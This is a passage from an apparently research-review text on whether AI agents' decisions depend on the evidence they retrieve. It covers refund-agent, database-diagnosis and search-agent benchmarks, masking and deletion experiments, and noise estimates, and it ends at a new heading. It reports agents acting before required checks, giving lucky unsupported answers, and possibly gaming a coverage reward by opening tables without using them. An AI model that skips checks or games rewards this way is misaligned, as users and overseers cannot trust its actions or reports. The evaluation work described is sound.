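Lin and colleagues changed one record at a time in business tasks such as issuing refunds and filing reports, whereas the Oslo experiment exchanged one whole set of logs for another. Their benchmark, SafeActBench (October 2026), contains 656 simulated cases from six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In most cases, an agent looks up facts through tools and then takes an action or stops. An action is not quite a verdict, but we can still ask whether the agent would have done the same without the record.

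### What an agent must establish before a refund

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, C2. Before issuing it, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. An agent could skip these checks, still issue the correct refund, and receive a success message, but nothing it had looked up would support the refund.

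SafeActBench detects this with an evidence ledger, which links each fact to the tool call that returned it and to the charge, person or document it describes. Out-of-date facts don't count. An ordinary program then replays the agent's run and checks whether the agent had established every requirement before it acted. The agent never sees the list of requirements.

The program doesn't read the agent's reasoning, and the scoring doesn't use a language model. Human reviewers checked the program's labels for 300 actions and disagreed with 3 of the 150 "supported" labels and 2 of the 150 "unsupported" labels.

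### Acting before the evidence is complete

Lin and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each model in two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools. In the 131 cases that call for a single action, agents acted before completing the required investigation in 37.0 to 66.9% of the episodes where they attempted an action. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was near the lower end, at 38.8%. When agents finished investigating first, nine of the ten model-harness combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time.

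The measure is strict because an action counts as premature if the agent missed even one required lookup, and these cases require between six and seven on average. An agent that skipped a minor check therefore counts the same as one that never opened the charge.

Checking the order of events is still an easy way to rule out dependence, though it can't confirm it. If the agent issued the refund before it read anything about C2's eligibility, the refund can't have depended on the eligibility record. Anyone with the tool logs can run the same test on a security agent if the logs also show when the agent settled on its verdict.

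An evaluation that looks only at outcomes will pass an agent that skipped a required check but still reached the correct result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on an airline's customer-service tasks. In 8 to 17% of the runs where the agent changed a booking, the outcome was correct but the agent had skipped a check that the airline's policy required. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instead counts individual changes within successful runs, and finds that 25.4% of an agent's changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required earlier lookup.

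### Removing or altering one record

For the intervention, Lin and colleagues took 43 of the single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. The request and the tools stayed the same. They ran three configurations, each a model in the harness associated with it. The table compares the same cases with and without the record. (The counts follow from the case-by-case changes that the paper reports.)

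| Model | Acted with the record | Acted without it | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 of 42 | 22 of 42 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 42 of 43 | 23 of 43 | 44.2 |

One unaltered DeepSeek run failed for technical reasons, which leaves 42 pairs. Across all completed runs without the record, the three agents acted in 53.5%, 46.5% and 53.5% of cases.

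In 22 of the cases, the researchers also made a version that kept the record but changed one field so that the record ruled the action out. This lowered the probability of acting by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. DeepSeek's drop of 70.0 points corresponds to 14 of 20 cases. It had acted in at least 19 of those 20 with the original record, so it still acted in five or six when the altered record ruled the action out.

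Lin and colleagues say that their analysis captures "observable support rather than internal reliance". That describes the ledger well but understates what the intervention shows. Dependence, as defined earlier, is a difference between two probabilities of acting, and the drops in the table estimate that difference. On average, withholding the record lowered the probability of acting by roughly 0.4. The experiment doesn't show how the record had its effect.

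The agents may have stopped simply because they had lost a detail they needed for the action, such as an amount or an account number. They may also have reacted to the gap itself, and would have hesitated over any missing record. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by removing single facts and leaving the rest of each record in place. The 1,363 removed facts include 419 irrelevant ones, such as the display label of a cost centre. If removing the label stopped a payment as often as removing the authorisation limit, the agent would be reacting to gaps in general. SafeActBench has no such control, so part of its 37 to 45 points may be unrelated to what the records contained.

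The tool logs do little to distinguish the two kinds of episode. Agents acted in 66 of the episodes without the record, and in 65 of those they had queried the tool that should have returned it. They also queried it more often than before. DeepSeek went from 1.12 queries per case to 2.57. The paper notes that a query to the right tool doesn't prove that the agent asked for the missing record, or that it saw the gap before acting. A reader who checked only whether the agent had consulted the right source would have approved nearly all of these actions.

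### How much of the effect is noise

An agent that acts half the time without a record might have an even chance of acting in every case, or it might always act in half of the cases and never in the others. Distinguishing these possibilities requires repeated runs. Lin and colleagues ran the unaltered cases twice but don't report how often the two runs disagreed, and they ran each altered case once. They ran the main benchmark three times, and no configuration's overall success rate varied by more than 1.4 percentage points, but that rate can stay stable even if many cases change in opposite directions.

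Their counts do allow a rough upper limit on the noise floor. If an agent acts in a share *p* of unaltered runs, two runs of the same case will disagree at most 2p(1 − p) of the time on average. This limit is about 5% for DeepSeek (*p* = 41/42) and Qwen (*p* = 42/43), far too little to explain their drops. For GLM (*p* = 36/43) it is 27%, so individual changes in its decisions could more easily be noise.

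The best evidence on the altered cases comes from a second experiment, which ran DeepSeek and GLM on the same cases in another harness, Inspect. With the record missing, DeepSeek's decisions in the two harnesses differed in only 6 of 43 cases, while coin tosses would have differed in about 21. Whether DeepSeek acts without the record therefore depends mostly on the case.

The Inspect results also hint at which cases these are. In the 20 DeepSeek cases that also had a contradicted version, removing the record prevented 14 actions. The published totals imply that it prevented only 5 in the other 22. For GLM, removing the record prevented a net 9 to 11 actions in the 22 cases with a contradicted version and 2 to 4 in the other 21. The average drop seems to combine a group of cases where the record mattered a lot with one where it hardly mattered. In the second group, the agent may have been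 able to find the same fact elsewhere, or the records may have been less decisive than the benchmark assumes.

The larger drop under contradiction comes only from cases in the first group, where removal also worked well. In Inspect, DeepSeek acted in 5 of these 20 cases whether the record was missing or contradicted. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that contradiction restrains agents more than removal does.

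### The requester's claim, and other probes

Lin and colleagues then still withheld the decisive record but changed what else the agent saw. In one version, they gave it the relevant tool responses in a single package. In another, the requester said someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. They also tried an urgent tone and an explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety. The table shows how many of the 43 cases ended in an action.

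| What the agent saw, with the record missing | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Tool responses in one package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester's claim that the record was fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Urgent tone | 18 | 18 | 23 of 42 |
| Explicit warning | 21 | 20 | 21 |

The package made a statistically clear difference only for Qwen. Urgency and the warning made no clear difference for any model. In a further test, adding irrelevant records to the package led agents to make about one more query per case but did not clearly change how often they acted.

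The requester's claim had by far the largest effect. Although its wording invites action, the agents became less willing to act when the requester vouched for the record.

Lin and colleagues describe this as a response to a conflict, since the requester vouches for a record that the tools can't produce. But the agent also learns from the claim that this record matters, so it may notice a gap it would otherwise have overlooked. The general warning doesn't rule this out, because it didn't mention any record. Models may also have learned in training to distrust people who ask them to skip a check. Two further conditions would help separate these explanations. The requester could mention the record without vouching for it, or vouch for a record that the agent could still read.

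An unverified claim doesn't always make agents more careful. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a scenario in which a customer asks to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning, which would entitle them to a refund. Several times, the agent accepted this without looking up the date. It could have checked the claim, but no failed lookup had given it a reason for doubt. In SafeActBench, the agent had both an unverified claim and a gap in the evidence.

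The retrieved records were the same with and without the requester's claim, so someone reading the agent's report could miss why it stopped. Suppose DeepSeek stops and explains that it could not find the eligibility record. That would be true and a good reason to stop, but it would leave out the claim, which made the difference. The record was also missing in the 23 cases where DeepSeek acted without the claim, and adding that one sentence cut those 23 to 6.

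### From actions to verdicts

A security agent usually recommends or classifies, and may have no power to pay, delete or send anything. If agents were known to be more careless about verdicts than about actions, or less careless, the refund results could set a lower or upper limit on their carelessness about verdicts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the difference is small. It gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline because of a single change. About half of the pairs asked for a change to some system, and the rest asked only for a report or an analysis. Of the tasks they should have declined, the models declined 58.5% of those that asked for a system change and 61.8% of those that asked for a report or an analysis.

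Pairs with conflicting evidence were the hardest of the eight types. On average, models handled both versions correctly in only 28% of them. When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had shown it to the agent. So an agent can retrieve a record without letting it affect the outcome, including when the outcome is a report.

The 50% rate of acting without a decisive record is less likely to carry over to investigating agents. Lin and colleagues also showed agents a proposed action with the tool results and asked them to answer "allow", "block" or "defer". A third of the cases lacked a decisive record, so the right answer was "defer". GLM, in the same harness as before, judged 94 of 99 cases correctly, so it must have deferred in at least 28 of the 33 with a record missing. When its job was to carry out the request, it went ahead in 20 of 43 cases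 without a decisive record. The two sets of cases differ, and in the judging task the agent didn't have to find the evidence. Still, the difference in results is large enough to suggest that agents notice missing evidence more readily when they are judging an action than when they are carrying one out. An investigating agent's job is somewhere in between, because it judges a case but has to collect the evidence first.

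An agent's default can also change with its role. In SafeActBench, the request pushes the agent towards acting. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) made models gatekeepers, gave them the evidence, and asked only whether an action should proceed. The models blocked 28.1% of the permissible actions and allowed 1.0% of the impermissible ones.

Some of those scenarios come in pairs, one modelled on a well-known scandal and one that looks similar but includes evidence clearing the action. In one pair, the first scenario is a plan to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients by a method that a legal review had found unlawful. The second is a single notice with every legal check signed off. All 30 model configurations blocked the first, and 24 also blocked the second. Across all such scenarios, accuracy was 98.5% on the scandals and 63.8% on their cleared counterparts.

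The counterparts differ in more than evidence, and the right answers are debatable, so what looks like a verdict reached regardless of the evidence may not be one. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three human raters, the gap shrank from 34.6 points to about 4.

Their test includes the repeated runs that the SafeActBench intervention lacks. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right answer in most of its five runs on 99 of the 106 scenarios, but in all five on only 84, so its answer changed between identical runs on at least 15. Consistent answers would not have shown that it was using the evidence. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that a financial agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time.

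The biggest difference between a refund and a security alert is what happens when the agent finds no evidence. An agent that declines a refund because a record is missing has usually made the safe choice. In the alert-triage experiments, agents that found nothing usually answered "benign", which closes the case. If an agent answers "benign" by default, deleting records from a harmless case will rarely change its verdict, even if the agent reads every record and would respond to signs of an attack. A tester who did only this would conclude that the evidence made no difference. To find out, the tester would have to change a record in the harmless case so that it points to an attack, or start from a real attack and remove the records that reveal it.

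## Database faults: correct diagnoses with and without inspected evidence

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a benchmark for database agents, plants faults in data pipelines and asks agents to find them. A data pipeline is a chain of tables, each computed from earlier ones, that ends in something people read, such as a revenue dashboard. The faults include renamed columns, duplicated records and tables joined on the wrong key. Software reruns the pipeline with the fault in place and records the symptom. Because the planted fault and the links between tables are known, the software can also work out a reference path of evidence between symptom and cause without human labelling.

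The agent receives the symptom, a list of tables and a list of possible fault types. It can read table definitions, sample rows, run queries, open logs and incident reports, and trace which tables feed which. Its verdict names the faulty object and the type of fault.

### Two agents with the same correct answer

In the paper's running example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. No test has failed and no error message has appeared. The fault is in the exchange-rate table, where a date is off by one day, so the pipeline uses the previous day's rates. The payments table holds payments converted into dollars at these rates, the revenue table adds them up, and the dashboard reads the revenue table. The reference path consists of the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables.

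Two agents both name the exchange-rate table. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces the dependencies. The other reads only the dashboard figure and the log of the last build, and then guesses. Kwok and colleagues tell them apart by evidence recall:

evidence recall = objects on the reference path that the agent inspected / all objects on the reference path.

The first agent scores 3/3. The paper gives the second 1/3, although neither the dashboard nor the log is on the listed path, so one of those reads must have counted towards a table. A correct diagnosis is "unsupported" if its evidence recall is below 1/2, and the unsupported rate is the share of correct diagnoses that are unsupported. The tools record each inspection, so an agent gets no credit for claiming an inspection it didn't make.

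Evidence recall therefore shows that the agent queried the relevant objects. It is only a rough measure of how well the evidence supports the diagnosis, because there may be other good routes to the same cause. When Kwok and colleagues reconstructed their 64 main tasks, they found 7 in which a shortest route from symptom to cause could cover less than half of the reference path. They also acknowledge that evidence recall doesn't measure whether the diagnosis depended on the evidence.

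### The main result

Seven models attempted each of the 64 tasks twice, for a total of 896 investigations. They gave 431 correct diagnoses, of which 75, or 17.4%, were unsupported. (The counts for each model follow from the published rates.)

| Model | Correct, of 128 | Unsupported | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 13 | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81 | 14 | 17.3% |
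| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 12 | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53 | 9 | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39 | 9 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 4 | 16.0% |

The unsupported rate doesn't clearly vary with capability. Its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.25 (p = 0.59), while a regression on the individual correct answers gives a positive association, with an interval that includes zero. With so few unsupported answers per model, the test could easily miss a moderate trend. The number of unsupported answers, unlike the rate, rises from 4 for the weakest model to 13 or 14 for the strongest three, because stronger models give more correct answers, both supported and unsupported.

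The rate of unsupported answers depends on the threshold used. In a larger pool of 20,026 investigations, it was 31% with a threshold of 0.3, 41% with 0.5 and 70% with 0.6. The ranking of fault types by this rate changed much less.

High coverage does not show that an agent understood what it opened. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol inspected similar shares of the reference path on average (84% and 82%), but Gemini was right in 20% of investigations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 69%. In a smaller test, the fault was that the database had stopped enforcing a rule that order numbers must be unique. GPT-4o mini opened the rule in all 30 runs, and the tool's output showed that it was not enforced and that one row violated it, but the model gave another diagnosis every time. In *EviRCA* (2026), which diagnoses faults in networks of small software services, most of the remaining failures are also wrong decisions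 about evidence that the system had already found.

### Error messages as a shortcut

All 75 unsupported answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test.

| Symptom | Investigations | Correct | Unsupported | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 602 | 326 | 75 | 23.0% |
| Silent fault | 294 | 105 | 0 | 0% |

The lucky guess in the exchange-rate example is thus of a kind that never occurred in the main test, because that fault is silent.

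When a column is renamed, the next table in the chain still refers to the old name, so the build fails with an error that names the missing column. An agent can take a shortcut by inferring the rename from this message without opening the table where it happened. In an earlier pilot, GPT-5 diagnosed every renamed column correctly, but it inspected only 37% of the path on average, and 92% of its runs ended in an unsupported correct answer. A silent fault produces no such message, so an agent has to trace the dependencies to diagnose it, and the models failed more often on these tasks.

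The two rows of the table also contain different kinds of fault, so the message may not explain the whole difference. In one experiment, Kwok and colleagues withheld the logs but left the precise symptom in the instructions, and GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 43% to 42%. In another, they also replaced the symptom with a generic description, and GPT-5 mini's unsupported correct answers fell from 3 in 20 runs to none, while its total correct answers fell from 7 to 2. These numbers are very small, but they fit the explanation that the wording of the symptom produced some of the answers.

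If so, "unsupported" is too harsh for some of the 75. An engineer who reads that a column is missing and suspects a rename is reasoning from evidence, and the verdict depends on that evidence. The scoring doesn't count the error message because it isn't on the reference path. The agent skipped the check that would have confirmed its suspicion. The rule numbers in ALERT-BENCH's security alerts are a similar clue, since they nearly identified the attacks by themselves.

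Agents in other fields also reach correct results through weak processes. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes an agent that correctly blamed a mismatch between two labels in a cloud system's configuration without ever checking the mismatch directly. In *AgentLens* (2026), 10.7% of the coding-agent runs that passed their tests were "Lucky Passes", which reached a correct program through a weak process. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. It isn't directly comparable with the unsupported rate because it measures the quality of the whole process.

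### Masking the inspected evidence

The remaining 356 correct diagnoses had adequate coverage, and Kwok and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether agents had used what they inspected. DeepSeek-V4-Flash first investigated 55 tasks normally. When it investigated them again, any tool call that would have newly exposed an object on the reference path returned a notice of restricted access instead of the result. The notice contained no rows, table definitions, dependencies or logs. The agent could then continue in any way.

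In the normal runs, 17 diagnoses were correct with adequate coverage, and 3 were correct but unsupported. Masking changed the submitted cause in 2 of the 17 cases and in none of the 3.

Two in 17 is 12%, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 34%. The unsupported group, with three cases, is too small for a useful comparison. If its true rate were also 12%, all three cases would show no change 69% of the time. Even 34% would be low for evidence that is supposed to establish the diagnosis. Withholding a single decisive record had a much larger effect on the same model in Lin and colleagues' business tasks.

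One possible explanation for this result is that the agent found the same facts elsewhere, since duplicated records in one table usually produce duplicates in the tables computed from it. The agent may also have found them by querying the same object again. The paper describes masking the call that first exposes an object but doesn't say whether a second query to that object was masked too.

The agent may also have had enough information to diagnose the fault before it reached the first masked object, either from the symptom or from tables off the reference path. The notice itself may have helped the agent narrow down the fault, because only objects on the reference path returned it.

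Or the diagnosis may really have been independent of the retrieved evidence, despite the agent's high evidence recall.

Finally, the two changes may have been noise. The pilot compared two separate runs and had no repeat without masking, so it is unknown how many diagnoses would have changed anyway. Some changes were to be expected, because the 17 cases were chosen for being right the first time, and an agent that is right by luck will sometimes be wrong on a second attempt. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system for diagnosing rare diseases, gives a rough idea of how many. Its developers removed a component that runs after the system has ranked the diagnoses and so can't affect the ranking. Whether the top diagnosis was right still changed for 57 of 624 patients (9%), because the model had generated the ranking again. The model ran at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.3, the same as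 in DataTrace's main test where a model allowed it. At that rate, one or two of the 17 diagnoses would have changed without masking, which is consistent with the two changes in the pilot.

The pilot therefore can't establish that the agent used the evidence, or that it didn't.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would save each investigation just before the agent reaches the reference path, then continue it several times under different conditions, much as *Bridge Evidence* does after deleting a document. Starting from the same point matters because whole runs vary a lot. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten identical runs.

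| Condition | What a change in the diagnosis would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing masked | The noise floor |
| Reference path masked at every query | Dependence on those particular records |
| Path and all other copies of the same facts masked | Dependence on the facts, wherever they appear |
| All tool results masked from the start of the run | Dependence on anything retrieved |
| Path altered so that it implicates another table | Use of the records' content |

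If redundant evidence explains the pilot result, changes should stay near the noise floor in the second condition and rise in the third. If earlier steps explain it, changes should rise only in the fourth. If the agent ignores its evidence, changes should stay near the noise floor in every condition. The fourth condition needs its own unmasked repeats, also run from the start, because a whole run varies more than the end of one. The tester should also restrict some unrelated tables in every masked condition, so that the restriction notices don't reveal which tables are relevant.

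The last condition also makes it easier to distinguish an effect from noise, because noise has no preferred direction. In *TriEx* (2026), a study of language models playing games, changing a model's stated beliefs altered its decisions about as often as rerunning it did. But the changes after an intervention tended to go in the direction of the intervention, while those between reruns didn't. If altered records point to the payments table and the new diagnoses mostly name that table, that is much better evidence that the records influenced the diagnoses than a count of changed answers. The code for the DataTrace pilot already has a mode for substituting misleading evidence, but Kwok and colleagues report results only for masking.

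The experiment would also have to be larger. Suppose that 10% of diagnoses change in plain reruns and 30% under masking. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester needs about 60 well-supported correct cases in each condition. The pilot got 17 from 55 tasks, so at that rate it would have needed about 190. (Whether experts would consider the inspected evidence sufficient is also still open, as Kwok and colleagues have tried out their review form only with simulated raters.)

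### Training agents on coverage

Kwok and colleagues also used evidence recall to train agents. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate example investigations that inspected the path and ruled out misleading clues. Correct diagnoses rose from 22.8% to 34.1%, but the unsupported rate also rose, from 9.8% to 39.3%. The model seems to have learned to give decisive answers without learning to look for the evidence on new tasks. Training it to prefer a well-investigated answer over the same answer given directly didn't help either.

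Reinforcement learning worked better. The agent attempted each task twelve times, the software scored every attempt, and training made the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely. Correct attempts scored higher if they covered more of the path. On about 500 test investigations, correct diagnoses rose from 29.2% to 36.7% and the unsupported rate fell from 16.3% to 5.4%.

The agent might have learned to use the evidence, or only to open more tables before submitting an answer it had already chosen. Either would raise the reward. A control experiment on renamed columns helps distinguish the two because it rewarded only correctness.

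| Training, tested on renamed columns | Unsupported rate | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 0.426 |
| Reward for correctness only | 29.2% | 0.589 |
| Reward for correctness and coverage | 20.8% | 0.625 |

Rewarding correctness alone produced 80% of the fall in unsupported answers. This reward is the same for a correct guess and a correct investigation, so it should increase inspection only if attempts that inspect the path are right more often. If, for example, they are right 80% of the time and guesses 50% of the time, they will score above average more often, and training will favour them. The correctness-only control is therefore better evidence that inspection is useful than the larger improvement under the coverage reward, which rewarded visits directly. It is still a correlation across attempts, and only for one fault type.

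The gains are also uneven. On two pipelines the model had never trained on, training with the coverage reward cut the unsupported rate for renamed columns from 72% to 38% and from 77% to 61%. An older 14-billion-parameter model barely improved, apparently because it almost never inspected the path for this fault, so training had no good attempts to reinforce. On the main set of tasks, a stronger 27-billion-parameter model gave 75 correct diagnoses before a related form of training and 77 after, with 10 unsupported both times.

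Running the masking experiment on the agent before and after training would show whether its diagnoses had become more dependent on the evidence. Kwok and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Rewarding dependence directly

Another option is to build masking into the reward. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, trained agents that answer questions by searching text. After each search, they calculated how likely the agent's next step was with the results visible and with the results masked. The reward for a step of m tokens is

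(1/m) × [log P(step given visible results) − log P(step given masked results)].

The measure is zero if the results made no difference to the step. Masking leaves the text in place but blocks the model's attention to it, so there is no notice for the agent to react to. Masking requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have.

This reward makes agents respond more to everything they retrieve, including irrelevant text. Guo and colleagues compared three kinds of training using the larger of two models.

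| Reward | Runs using supporting evidence | Runs using irrelevant evidence | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Dependence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

It seems necessary to reward both correctness and dependence on evidence, because an agent rewarded only for correctness can answer from memory, and one rewarded only for dependence can follow whatever it happens to read. However, the first two columns rest on judgements of whether a run used the evidence. The team's published procedure has GPT-5.5 make such judgements by reading the run, so these columns have the same weakness as any reading of an evidence trail.

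An agent can also earn the reward when the evidence has no effect on its answer. The reward covers every word of the agent's next step, including its written reasoning, so an agent that repeats phrases from a search result will score well even if its next search is one it would have run anyway. *CARE-3D* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, avoids this by measuring how the returned evidence changes the likelihood of the correct answer. Before this training, the model made 317 errors on one test set, and masking the evidence left the wrong answer unchanged in 103 of them. The study also edits the evidence in two ways, one that changes the correct answer and one that doesn't, and checks whether the agent's answer changes only when it should. A tester could do the same with a database by moving the fault to another table in one edit and altering an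 unrelated column in the other.

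## Search agents: replaying an investigation after one change

A query can matter to an investigation even if its results don't bear on the verdict, because they may supply the name that makes the next query possible. In an example from *Bridge Evidence*, a search agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. Its first search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. The passage didn't mention her party or any bills, so it wasn't enough to answer the question. But the agent used Lingle's name in its next query, which returned the passage that gives her party.

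A log entry that links a network address to a particular laptop would work the same way. It contains no information about an attack, but the agent needs it to know which laptop to investigate.

The Hawaii example is ambiguous. The paper also mentions that the agent read at its first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. That text contains both the name and the party, so if it came from a different passage, it was redundant evidence and deleting the first passage might have changed nothing.

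Early results can also steer an agent towards one side of a question. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents search fixed pools of studies taken from systematic reviews, and ranked either the supporting or the opposing studies first. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average direction of the studies the agents opened differed by 0.24 between the two rankings. Someone who reads only the final report can't detect this, because every citation in it may be accurate.

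### Deleting one passage and continuing

The agent in *Bridge Evidence* is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. It searches Wikipedia up to four times per question and sees at most ten passages per search. The questions come from HotpotQA, a standard set in which most answers require combining facts from two articles.

1. Run the agent once and log every thought, query and passage.
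2. Pick one passage that the agent saw, and keep the log up to that search.
3. Return the search results without that passage.
4. Let the agent continue until it answers.
5. Compare the answer, the next query and the number of turns with the original run.

The comparison gives three differences, each positive if the passage helped:

Δanswer = F1 of the original answer − F1 of the replayed answer

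Δquery = nDCG of the original next query − nDCG of the replayed one

Δturns = turns in the replay − turns in the original

F1 here measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. nDCG measures how highly a search ranks the passages that the question requires. Both run from 0 to 1. The paper rescales each difference by its observed range and adds them up:

score = (Δanswer + 1)/2 + (Δquery + 1)/2 + (Δturns + 2)/5

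If deleting a passage changes nothing, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. A score above 1.4 means the passage helped on balance. One extra turn adds 0.2, the same as a 0.4 drop in the answer's F1, so a passage can count as having helped even if the agent gave the same answer one turn later without it.

For comparison, the study measured how useful each passage was on its own. A fresh reader, meaning a language model with no search history, answered the question once with only that passage and once with no passage. The difference in F1 between the two answers is the passage's stand-alone value.

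### What 23,322 deletions found

The study began with 1,000 questions and dropped 74 runs that ended after a single turn, leaving 23,322 deletions. The rank correlation between stand-alone value and the replay score was −0.026, or practically zero.

| | Score above 1.4 | Score of 1.4 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Passage helped a fresh reader | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Passage didn't help a fresh reader | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

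The paper's headline figure is that 35.7% of passages affect the search but have no stand-alone value. As the paper acknowledges, this mostly follows from the lack of correlation between the two. 36.85% of passages scored above 1.4, and 96.7% didn't help the fresh reader. If these two properties were unrelated, 35.6% of passages (0.3685 × 0.967) would have both.

The fresh reader also performed poorly. Its average F1 was 0.012 with no passage and 0.017 with one, so nearly every passage fell in the bottom row. The study therefore repeated the analysis with scores from two search-ranking methods in place of the reader's, using the 9,600 passages on which the methods agreed. Of these passages, 27.2% ranked low and scored above 1.4. The paper considers this the stronger evidence, and it does show that the lack of correlation isn't specific to the weak reader. But 72.9% of the passages ranked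 low and 37.1% scored above 1.4, so 27.1% would be expected to do both if ranking and score were independent.

The median effect of deleting a passage was zero for the answer, the next query and the number of turns. The mean change in the answer was −0.0225, so deletion made the answer very slightly better on average. The mean combined score was 1.391, just below the score that indicates no effect.

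Some answers changed even though the average change was small. The change in F1 had a standard deviation of 0.41, and since no single change can exceed 1, F1 must have changed after at least 17% of deletions. If every change were all or nothing, about 7% of deletions would have turned a correct answer wrong and about 10% would have turned a wrong answer correct. Perhaps some passages help and others mislead to about the same degree, but random variation between runs would produce a similar balance.

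The paper tests its explanation, that useful passages supply names for the next query, on the original runs. Names concentrated in the passages needed for the answer appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other passages. This fits the explanation but is only a correlation, and the paper doesn't mention excluding names already in the question, such as "Hawaii". A second test, which used a stricter threshold of 1.6, did not support the explanation. Names from passages that had an effect but no stand-alone value appeared in the next query 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for names from passages with neither. The Hawaii example shows how a passage can matter, but the paper doesn't show that most of the 35.7% matter in that way.

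### How much of the effect could be instability

Like the masking pilot on database faults, *Bridge Evidence* reports no replays with nothing deleted, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance. The agent always chose its most probable next word, which removes the largest source of randomness, and the researchers expect the rest to average out over the many deletions.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the remaining randomness in the same model on maths problems. Matteson changed a single word fragment where the model had nearly chosen another, let the model continue, and estimated the effect on the final answer. When the continuations always used the most probable next word, two identical passes disagreed in 13.8% of cases about whether the effect was positive, negative or zero. When Matteson fed the saved text back in as a new prompt, which is how a replay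 from a log normally works, the disagreement with the first pass rose to 40.2%.

Rounding causes the disagreements. A processor adds numbers in an order that depends on what else it is computing, and a different order can round to a slightly different total, which can change a close choice. The disagreements disappeared with software that fixes the order. These rates would be too high for the deletion of an average passage, because the experiment targeted close choices and left out cases where every estimate was zero.

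Small differences can also grow over a long run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs with identical setups often diverged within the first few percent of the text and ended up following different strategies. How much runs diverge depends on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models five times on each of 20 HotpotQA questions at the least random setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0 distinct sequences of actions per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3.

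Noise of this kind affects some results in *Bridge Evidence* more than others. In Matteson's experiment the errors averaged out to about zero, but they still changed which word fragments passed a threshold for importance. Noise could likewise change which passages pass the 1.4 cut-off. Nobody has measured how often a replay with nothing deleted scores differently from the original run, but suppose 60% did, half of them higher and half lower. Then 30% of passages would score above 1.4 without having had any effect, and only about 7 of the 36.85 percentage points would need another explanation. Each original run also serves as the baseline for about 25 deletions, so one lucky correct answer can make 25 passages look useful.

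The lack of correlation is harder to attribute to noise. If only a share r of the variation in a score is real, noise shrinks the score's correlation with anything else to about √r times its true value. Even if nine tenths of the variation in the replay score were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would still show up as about 0.16, which a study this large would detect. A score that was almost entirely noise would correlate with nothing, however, and unaltered replays are needed to rule out that possibility.

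*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing games of deception, includes such replays. It saves the state of the game at the start of each day, then replays the day with one player's language rewritten and twice with no changes. The altered and unaltered replays share the model's responses up to the first rewritten speech, so they can differ only after that point.

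Scoring the finished transcript avoids the instability but misses evidence like the Lingle passage. *LOTAPO* (2026) replaces one search and its results with a deletion marker, leaves the other searches in place, and measures the probability of the correct answer without letting the agent continue. If a tester did this to the first search about Hawaii, the second query would still contain Lingle's name and its results would still give her party, so the first search would seem to have contributed very little.

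Freezing the searches doesn't remove all the noise either. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved GPT-5.4's searches, changed the order or formatting of the retrieved pages, and had the model rewrite only its answer. When they repeated this step without changing anything, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page flipped. The experiment was still informative on average. In the original runs, the model had cited 85.1% of pages ranked first and 42.8% of those ranked fifth. But swapping a page with a competing one changed its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and by zero in a second test. Much of the original gap probably arose because search engines rank better pages higher.

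### Editing the reasoning instead of the evidence

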